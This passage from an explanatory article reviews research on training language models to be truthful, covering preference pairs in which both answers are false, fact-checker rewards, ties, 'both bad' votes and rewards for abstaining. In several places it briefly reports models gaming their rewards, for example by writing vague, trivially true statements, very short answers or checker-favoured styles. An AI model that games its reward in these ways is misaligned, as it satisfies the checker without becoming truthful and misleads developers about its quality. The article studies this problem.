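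For long answers, labelling pairs by factual accuracy preserves information that a true-or-false verdict on each answer would lose. If one biography has four false claims out of ten and another has seven, the first is preferred, with a score of 0.6 against 0.3, whereas a true-or-false verdict would mark both as false. The label does not record that both are bad, but each biography is also paired with up to nine others, some of which may be better.

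The two television answers each make one false claim, so both score 0 and the pair is left out of training. The model therefore learns nothing from the pair, whereas in the two-feature example it learned from such pairs to prefer confidence.

Tian and colleagues also tried a method that needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the most common group. As the paper describes it, the score ignores whether the claim belongs to that group. If 19 of the 20 answers to where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born are "Paris", the claim that he was born in Rome also scores 0.95. The method therefore favors topics on which the model is confident. That is closer to a test of honesty than of truthfulness, and a model that consistently believes a misconception could get a high score by repeating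 it.

### Fewer errors than ordinary RLHF

The table shows the average number of correct and false claims per answer from Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-chat is Meta's own version, trained with ordinary RLHF.

| Training | Biographies, correct / false | Medical answers, correct / false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| DPO, labels from Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
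| DPO, labels from the model's confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Models trained with Wikipedia labels had a share of false claims 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. This comparison favors those models because they were trained on the exact task, while Llama-2-chat is a general assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied the same DPO training to Llama-2-chat, its share of false claims fell from 25.2% to 16.9% in biographies and from 36.4% to 31.8% in medical answers, with little change in the number of correct claims.

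The researchers used FActScore both to label the training pairs and to score the results, so they also hired people to check answers from the Llama-1 version against Wikipedia. These checkers found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. FActScore overstated the medical gain, measuring 27 points where the checkers found 18.

The trained models wrote in a flatter style. GPT-4 judged the Llama-1 version less conversational than the SFT model on 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. Tian and colleagues checked that the medical facts were relevant but did not test how well the models followed other instructions.

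### When truer answers make a model less accurate

A correct label can still make a model less accurate if the preferred answer contains facts the model has not learned. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed this with biographies from Llama-2-7B. When the model could consult retrieved documents, Wikipedia supported 55.4% of its claims, compared with 39.1% when it could not. Training a model with DPO to prefer the biographies written with documents lowered its accuracy from 35.7% to 23.5% and raised its false claims from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography.

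Using FActScore to choose winners and losers from the model's own unaided biographies worked better, raising accuracy from 37.9% to 41.6%. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on unfamiliar facts learns to supply details of that type whether or not it knows them. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) supports this with experiments in which fine-tuning on poorly known facts made models give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise have answered. A "both false" button would not solve this problem, because the preferred answer here is usually the truer one.

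Ordinary SFT can have the same effect, since people write answers from their own knowledge. When prompted with five example biographies, Llama-2-70B wrote biographies with an accuracy of 53.1%. After SFT on human-written answers to a wide range of instructions, it made more correct claims (21.1 per biography, up from 15.3) but about twice as many false ones (26.8, up from 13.5), and its accuracy fell to 44.7%.

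Lin, Gao and colleagues then applied DPO with a reward for following instructions. The model graded its own answers for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Its biographies became 22% longer and their false claims rose to 35.0, but its accuracy on a wider set of factual questions rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. The longer answers contained more false claims on all three of the paper's long-form tests, but the proportion of claims that were false did not always increase.

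### A separate reward for accuracy

FLAME changes both stages of training for instructions that call for facts. In SFT, the model imitates answers it wrote itself before any fine-tuning. For DPO, it writes four answers to each instruction, and a checker compares their claims with Wikipedia. The most accurate answer becomes the winner and the least accurate becomes the loser. The researchers drop the pair if the two differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale for following instructions. They mix these accuracy pairs with ordinary helpfulness pairs instead of combining accuracy and helpfulness into one score.

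The win rate in this table is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of the model in the first row. The last three columns show the share of supported claims in biographies and in answers to two sets of more varied factual questions.

| SFT answers to factual questions | DPO pairs | Win rate | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Helpfulness | 50.0% | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
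| Human | Accuracy | 40.8% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| Model's own | Helpfulness | 50.4% | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Model's own | Both (FLAME) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the accuracy pairs fairly well. Adding these pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points on biographies, 4.8 on Alpaca Fact and 3.9 on FAVA, with no loss of helpfulness. Most of FLAME's gain on biographies came from the change to SFT. Training on accuracy pairs alone made the model clearly less helpful.

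FLAME's biographies averaged 25.9 correct claims and 28.5 false ones, compared with 24.6 and 35.0 for the model in the first row, so it did not improve accuracy only by saying less. It did give less detail about an obscure actress, and it was still less accurate than the original model prompted with five examples.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, independently retrained the 70B models and got a less favorable result. The biography score was 54.2%, higher than the published one, but the win rate was only 37.7%. The original reward models and judge were unavailable, so the group used others, which may explain part of the loss.

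They also tried FLAME on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's preference training. FLAME didn't significantly change the model's accuracy on biographies (35.1% before, 33.8% after) or TruthfulQA (41.6% before, 42.4% after). They used smaller training budgets than the original papers and trained each method only once, so these results are stronger evidence that the gains are fragile than that they never existed.

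### Accurate claims that don't answer the question

Training can make a model's claims more accurate without making its answers more useful. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to pairs of answers with similar lengths but different accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of correct claims it made rose slightly. But a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% after SFT alone.

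In early experiments with reinforcement learning, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed accurate statements about immigration law.

They then added a bonus to the accuracy reward when a language model judged the new answer better than a reference answer. The win rate rose from 43.5% to 54.4%, and accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 68.1%. The bonus came from a pairwise comparison of general quality, much like those used in ordinary RLHF. Such comparisons can therefore protect qualities that a fact-checker doesn't measure, while a fact-checker can keep a preference for long answers from reducing accuracy.

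### True-or-false flags

Counting claims is expensive, and a simpler method gives each answer a single flag. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o-mini flag answers in an existing preference dataset as factual or not. If the preferred answer was false and the rejected one factual, they swapped the labels. They also changed the DPO loss:

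loss = −log σ( β( m − λ · d ) )

Here m is the difference between the two logarithms in the ordinary DPO loss, and A and B are again the preferred and rejected answers. The number d is 1 if A is factual and B is false, and 0 if both have the same flag. The researchers set λ to 100.

The extra term makes the model keep learning from pairs that differ in truth. The strength of each update is proportional to 1 − σ( β(m − λd) ). With β = 0.1, this factor starts at 0.5 for an ordinary pair and shrinks as the model learns the preference. When a factual answer is preferred to a false one, the factor starts above 0.9999 and stays near 1 until m approaches 100.

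Under the same formula, the extra term could help even without swapping labels. If a false answer is still marked as preferred, d is −1 and the update starts at about 0.00005, so the pair has almost no effect on the model. The table gives hallucination rates averaged over the five models on which Chaduvula and colleagues tested each change separately. They counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10 for accuracy.

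| Training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 20.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 20.0% |
| Swapped labels only | 16.3% |
| Extra term only | 13.1% |
| Both changes | 7.9% |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models in the full study, but a large improvement in one weak model offset most of this harm in the average. With both changes, the rate was lower than the original model's in six of the seven. It rose from 9.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-2-2B, contrary to the paper's claim of improvements across all models.

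### Training without false-false pairs

A factuality flag cannot rank two false answers. For the 10,000 of 45,000 pairs in which both answers were false, Chaduvula and colleagues kept the original preference and trained with ordinary DPO. If the original rater chose the more confident falsehood, training on that pair still rewards confidence, though pairs with a factual winner push the model more strongly toward truth.

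The researchers also trained five models without the false-false pairs, which tests the effect of those pairs more directly than training on wrong answers alone does. The accuracy score is out of 10.

| Model | Hallucination rate, with → without | Accuracy score, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.8% → 2.4% | 8.84 → 8.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% → 9.2% | 7.90 → 7.78 |
| Qwen2-7B | 8.2% → 6.2% | 7.60 → 8.12 |
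| Llama-3-8B | 15.4% → 17.6% | 7.00 → 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.8% → 6.2% | 8.26 → 8.34 |

The paper concludes that keeping the false-false pairs works better than removing them, mainly because Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate was three times as high without them. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 answers, with 4 hallucinations when the pairs were kept and 12 when they were removed. Another table in the paper gives 1.2%, or 6 answers, for what seems to be the same training. Accuracy was higher without the pairs in four of the five models. Overall, removing them made no clear difference.

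This result is mild evidence that such pairs don't do serious damage, at least when many other pairs strongly reward truth. The two-feature example also predicts this result when truth has a large enough weight. But GPT-4o-mini was instructed to flag anything vague, incomplete or unverifiable, so many of these "false" answers may have contained no false statement. The runs without these pairs also had 22% less training data.

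The main results depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the flags and then graded the trained models. Its accuracy scores also seem to have measured something besides accuracy. When a prompt asked for help breaking an agency's encryption, it gave 9 out of 10 to an answer that refused and 1 to an answer that complied, on the grounds that complying was illegal and unethical.

On the researchers' own test set, training with both changes raised the average accuracy score by 0.83 points over the original models. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of general instructions, the gain was only 0.01, though most models had little room to improve. Helpfulness on AlpacaEval also hardly changed. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, from 8.21 to 8.00.

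Qwen2.5-14B's score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA did rise, from 50.0% to 58.5%, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2% and SFT to 37.1%. These scores may be unreliable, because the paper gives identical results for two different multiple-choice measures in every row.

### What the checkers miss

Automatic checkers measure factual accuracy imprecisely. When Lin, Gao and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors their checker found, the correlation with a human ranking was only 0.34. If there were no ties, the two rankings would match on which of two answers had more errors about 67% of the time. The training labels are probably more reliable than that because they compare only the best and worst of four answers.

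VeriScore, a checker that uses web searches, is also wrong more often when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 300 claims they had labelled by hand. Where both annotators agreed, its verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it, so training on these labels may favor well-documented facts over obscure ones. When the researchers checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, measured accuracy fell by about 20 points for the models that gave long answers, far more than any of the training methods had changed it.

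*OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that FActScore also gives every claim the same weight. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), scores hardly changed when answers left out key information, and fell by only about 5–7% when the key information was wrong. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that mixed up two men named Dick Hanley and still scored 100%, because each claim was true of one of them. A label based on claim counts can therefore mark the more misleading of two false answers as the better one.

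Most of these tests use topics that are easy for a checker to verify. Tian and colleagues, for example, chose only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages. Checkers need a source that settles the matter, and an encyclopedia can't settle questions such as whether a user's business plan is sound. FLAME's gains on long answers also did not extend to multiple-choice TruthfulQA, where it scored 30.5%, the same as the ordinary DPO model.

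## Feedback that can say both answers are bad

A fact-checker that has to pick the more accurate of two answers can't record anything useful when both are equally false. Developers can learn more from such a pair by asking a different question. The table shows what a rater who knows that both television answers are false would record under different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What it records |
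|---|---|
| Forced choice | One answer is better than the other |
| Strength of preference | How much better it is |
| Tie | The two are about equally good |
| Discarding the pair | Nothing |
| "Both bad" vote | Neither answer is acceptable |
| Absolute rating | How good each answer is, such as 0 out of 4 |
| Added abstention | "I don't know" is better than either answer |
| Corrected answer | What the truth is, and that it is better than either answer |

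A rater who believed that television damages the eyes would give the falsehood a high rating, or write it down as the correction.

### Ties

Rao and Kupper added ties to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967 by requiring a larger gap in scores before a rater picks a side. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) brings their formula to DPO:

P(A preferred) = σ( r(A) − r(B) − α )

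P(B preferred) = σ( r(B) − r(A) − α )

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

α sets how readily raters declare a tie. At α = 0 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. At α = 1, raters declare a tie 46% of the time when two answers have equal scores and 10% of the time when one scores 3 higher.

The formula still depends only on the difference between the scores, so a tie cannot show that both answers are bad. Under DPO, a tied pair has no effect at first, because the two implicit scores start out equal and a tie is already as likely as it can be. If other training later favors one television answer over the other, the tied pair pulls their odds back toward those of the starting model, but it doesn't favor "I don't know" over either of them.

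A tie button could still change how much a reward model rewards confidence, but the direction is hard to predict. Suppose raters tie half of the false-false pairs that differ in confidence, choose the confident answer in 40%, and choose the hedged one in 10%. Rao and Kupper's formula then gives confidence a weight of 0.90, compared with 1.39 in the two-feature example. Davidson's 1970 formula leaves the weight at 1.39 because it ignores ties when calculating the odds between the two answers. If the raters who tied would have clicked at random under a forced choice, the confident answer would have received only 65% of the clicks and confidence a weight of 0.62, lower than either formula gives.

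There is little human data to settle this. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties helped, but lists the lack of human-labelled preference data with ties as a limitation.

### Rejecting both answers

Chatbot Arena, the voting website that supplied comparisons for the reading experiment, has a button for "both are bad". A developer who counts that vote as an ordinary tie loses the extra information. To keep it, the reward model needs a fixed standard that both answers can fail to meet. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) supplies one by treating rejection as a third option with a score of 0. For two answers, this gives

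P(A chosen) = e^r(A) / ( 1 + e^r(A) + e^r(B) )

P(neither) = 1 / ( 1 + e^r(A) + e^r(B) )

The 1 in each denominator is e⁰, where 0 is the rejection option's score. If the two television answers score 5 and 4, the formula predicts that raters will reject both 0.5% of the time. If they score −5 and −6, it predicts 99%. With a forced choice, the predicted rates would be the same for both sets of scores.

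A reward model can learn from rejections to score truths above falsehoods, even when no rater has compared a truth with a falsehood. Suppose raters reject 75% of pairs in which both answers are false and 10% of pairs in which both are true, and all the answers are equally confident. The scores that fit these rates are −1.79 for a falsehood and 1.50 for a truth, a gap of 3.3. This works only if raters apply the same standard to every question. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* lets the standard vary with the prompt. If raters are stricter on the questions that models get wrong, part of the gap comes from that strictness and not from whether the answers are true.

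Even with a perfect "both bad" label, the model doesn't learn what to say instead. Lowering every answer's score on a prompt by the same amount leaves the trained model unchanged, and the score of 0 is for rejecting both answers, not for a sentence such as "I don't know". A reward model has to learn separately how good that sentence is. It could score "I don't know" lower than the falsehoods if raters share the preferences of the participants in Bar-Or Nirman's study, who usually preferred a known falsehood to an admission of ignorance.

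### Strengths and ratings

Developers sometimes collect "both bad" votes and then leave them out of training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia gave annotators six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a seventh, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. They offered no option for equally good answers because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. They excluded all the "Neither response is valid" votes and the 22% of pairs on which annotators' preferences averaged about zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

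The same annotators also rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities, so the study could compare reward models trained on ratings with those trained on comparisons. Both kinds started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Training data for the reward model | RewardBench, overall | Correct over incorrect mathematics and code |
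|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Comparisons, strength ignored | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% | 96.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the feedback format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. That may be true for choosing the better of two answers, but their results are weaker evidence about pairs in which both answers are false. The comparison data left out the pairs that annotators had rejected, and RewardBench tests only which of two answers is better, not whether either is good enough to give. The only column of results that comes close to measuring truthfulness favors plain comparisons.

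The weighting by strength multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" vote counts as much as three "slightly better" votes. This helps if the strong votes are about substance, but a strong preference for a well-written falsehood over a clumsy one would also count three times as much as a slight preference.

Annotators who gave two answers the same helpfulness rating still agreed on a winner 45.5% of the time. Comparisons can therefore pick up differences that a five-point scale misses. When both answers are useless, a developer may not want to reward those differences.

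Even an absolute rating does little for truthfulness if the judge rarely marks an answer down for being false. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with a language model's rating of overall quality, from 0 to 10, as the reward. The share of false claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

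### Adding "I don't know" to the pair

Developers can keep pairwise comparisons and make sure that one of the two answers is an abstention. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, call their version reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. They sample several answers to each question from the model they want to train, and build a pair according to how many are correct:

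| Sampled answers | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Some correct | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| None correct | Refusal | Wrong answer |

If the model has not produced a refusal, the method adds one from a list of 50. When every sampled answer is false, the reward model is then trained to score an admission of ignorance above a false answer, rather than one false answer above another.

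The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat with PPO against a reward model that had learned from these pairs, and against one that had learned only from general helpfulness comparisons. On arithmetic questions the results were:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.1% | 59.4% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 27.4% | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| Knowledge feedback | 31.9% | 11.9% | 56.2% |

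Both reward models learned from pairs with one winner, so the pairwise format cannot explain the difference between the last two rows. The new pairs added a calculator check of each answer and a direct comparison between errors and refusals, both of which the helpfulness data lacked.

The gain was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the researchers used no correct answers in training. Instead, they treated a refusal as the preferred response when the model's own answers to a problem differed. Wrong answers fell from 73.8% to 40.4%, but correct answers also fell, from 24.6% to 17.0%. The method offers little protection against misconceptions that lead the model to give the same wrong answer every time, because those answers would pass the consistency check.

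In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues asked four language models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with six different sets of passages, three of which lacked the passage needed to answer it. This produced 2,400 answers and 3,600 possible comparisons. A language model labelled each answer, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. When the passages were insufficient, an abstention beat any attempt to answer, and two attempts tied. The researchers discarded all ties, which left 1,220 pairs, about a third of the total.

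The rule never rewards one unsupported answer for being better written than another. If at least one of the four models abstained, each unsupported answer still loses to an abstention. If all four tried to answer, the question contributes no pairs, even though every model failed on it. Discarding ties is therefore safest when something else guarantees an abstention, as in the method of Xu, Zhu and colleagues.

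At first, training on these pairs with DPO raised the share of test pairs in which an 8-billion-parameter model chose the right answer only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Abstentions tend to be shorter than attempted answers, so the model could learn to judge answers by length instead of evidence. After Franzone and colleagues rewrote refusals and rejected answers to make their lengths similar, accuracy reached 81.8%. They tested only whether models could pick the better of two answers, not whether the models wrote better answers.

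A rater who knows the truth could write a correction. It would be preferred to both false answers and, unlike a vote, would show the model what to say. But writing one takes more time and requires knowledge that raters often lack. It could also backfire, since Lin, Gao and colleagues found that training a model to prefer answers with facts it had not learned made its biographies less accurate. None of the experiments in this section tried written corrections.

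### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Grading each answer as right or wrong solves the problem of the false-false pair, because both answers can be marked wrong. But it creates a new problem if "I don't know" is also marked wrong. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits this argument to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

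Their alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Changing the reward for abstaining moves this threshold. If abstaining earns −0.5, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, and if abstaining earns 0.5, only when it is above 75%.

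Wei and colleagues trained models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If every sampled answer is false, as in a group containing only the two television answers, they all receive −1, none is above average, and the rewards produce no update. If the group also contained "I don't know", that answer's reward would be above average and training would make it more likely. Much like pairwise training, the three-way reward therefore depends on having an abstention to compare with the false answers.

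The next table averages results over four sets of factual questions for Llama-3.1-8B, which could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Knowledge feedback | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

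The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstentions, as expected from the argument about guessing. The three-way reward led to about 8 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the right-or-wrong reward, but also about 29 fewer wrong ones. That reduction in wrong answers is worth the lost correct ones for medical advice, though perhaps not for a pub quiz.

RLHF did no harm here, but when the model had to answer from memory, correct answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7% and wrong ones rose from 53.1% to 57.8%. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same training changed each figure by only about one percentage point.

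Changing the threshold also had roughly the expected effect. On test questions from CRAG, the only one of the four datasets that also supplied the training questions, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 lowered the share of wrong answers from 26.9% to 15.8% and the share of correct answers from 57.7% to 50.5%.

The three-way reward needs a reliable judge. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The rule probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so abstaining was the only safe choice.

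### Full marks for an abstention

Chen, Asai and colleagues went further and gave "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer. A language model compared each answer with web documents and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the model from always abstaining. In the optimal solution, answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, and only the false ones lose probability. In the earlier example, the model gave a true answer 20% of the time, abstained 10% of the time, and otherwise gave one of two falsehoods. With a small β, the falsehoods almost disappear, leaving the true answer at 67% and the abstention at 33%. If the model never finds the true answer, the probability goes to the abstention instead.

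After training, Qwen3-8B answered 26.8% of questions wrongly on PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, down from 71.2%. It abstained on 55.2%, and its correct answers fell only slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers prompted it to guess, it was right as often as before, so training had not erased its knowledge.

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5. The model's score for helpfulness on general instructions fell only slightly, from 54.7% to 53.9%.

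This all-or-nothing reward ignores differences between bad answers, so two biographies with four and seven false claims would both score 0. Yet it worked better than a reward based on the share of supported claims, which lowered the helpfulness score to 42.2% because the model learned to write vague, trivially true statements. A factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker also worked less well, because the model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. Recording which of two false answers is less wrong can be useful, but it also gives a model more ways to earn reward without becoming more truthful.

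The method has its own weaknesses. When the penalty for drift was too weak, the model earned the reward by writing very short answers. A false claim gets full marks if the documents don't mention its subject. The model also has to be able to abstain before training begins, because an answer it never gives can't earn a reward.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs of answers that differed in accuracy. This lowered the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 53.4%, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it to 37.5%. The DPO pairs came from the original model and never changed, whereas the reward was applied to new answers throughout training, so the gap does not show that pairs are a worse kind of feedback. In the TruthRL study, ordinary DPO left 51.1% of answers wrong, and three rounds of DPO with fresh pairs brought this down to 31.7%. A fourth round raised it to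 42.8%, so fresh pairs did not help reliably.

### When extra options distort the scores

One objection to richer feedback is that the usual formulas can give misleading results when applied to it. They assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences between texts break this rule because many texts are near-copies of one another.

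Their argument applies to truth. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a true answer to a false one. If they choose between one of each, the true answer gets the higher score. Now suppose they pick a favorite from three answers, two of which state the same truth in different words. The 60% who prefer the truth split their votes evenly, so each true answer gets 30% and the falsehood gets 40%. A reward model that fits these shares scores the falsehood 0.29 higher than either true answer. With β = 0.1, the optimal solution multiplies the falsehood's odds against either true answer by about 18.

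The problem gets worse as the model improves, because more of the sampled answers repeat the truth. Xu, Dong and colleagues prove a condition for a simple model of this kind. Under that condition, if 80% of sampled answers are true and raters choose from four, training favors the truth only if more than 66% of raters prefer it.

They also tested real reward models on answers to whether the physicist Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones, and simulated raters chose an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. One trained on sets of four answers, three of them from GPT-4, did worse than guessing. The answers differed in detail rather than truth, and the study used a single prompt, but the mechanism does not depend on either.

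This is more a reason to be careful with the formulas than to keep forced choices. The standard methods failed only when raters picked one favorite from more than two answers. If raters rank all the answers, as OpenAI's contractors did, 60% of raters still place each true answer above the falsehood, and training on the resulting pairs produces the correct order.

A "neither" option makes the problem worse, because it turns every pair into a choice among three. Suppose raters reject a falsehood half the time, whether they see it alone or next to a near-copy. The formula with a rejection option gives the falsehood a score of 0 in the first case and −0.69 in the second. A true answer's score also drops by 0.69 when it appears next to a near-copy, so a model would be penalized for repeating itself even when it is right. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* accepts the independence assumption as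 a tolerable approximation and notes that closely related answers would need a more complex formula.

### The missing comparison, and current practice

None of these studies isolates the effect of forcing a choice. That would require giving one group of raters a forced choice and another group the same pairs with a "neither" button, then training a model on each set of labels and comparing the models' truthfulness. Wang and colleagues included a "neither" button but discarded those votes. Knowledge feedback and the three-way reward produced fewer wrong answers than RLHF, but they also used correct answers or automatic checks that the RLHF raters did not have. Chaduvula and colleagues came closest when they removed false-false pairs from training and found no clear difference, but removing a pair gives the model no signal that both answers are bad.

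It is also unclear how much developers still depend on forced choices, because a handful of research papers cannot show what share of commercial training uses each kind of feedback. Lambert says that almost everyone who trains on preferences uses pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, and the legal study shows that researchers were still building such datasets in 2026. But Chen, Asai and colleagues describe right-or-wrong rewards as already successful in mathematics and coding, and their own work and TruthRL extend similar rewards to factual questions. Both projects started from models that had already been through general post-training, so they added these rewards to the usual process instead of replacing it.
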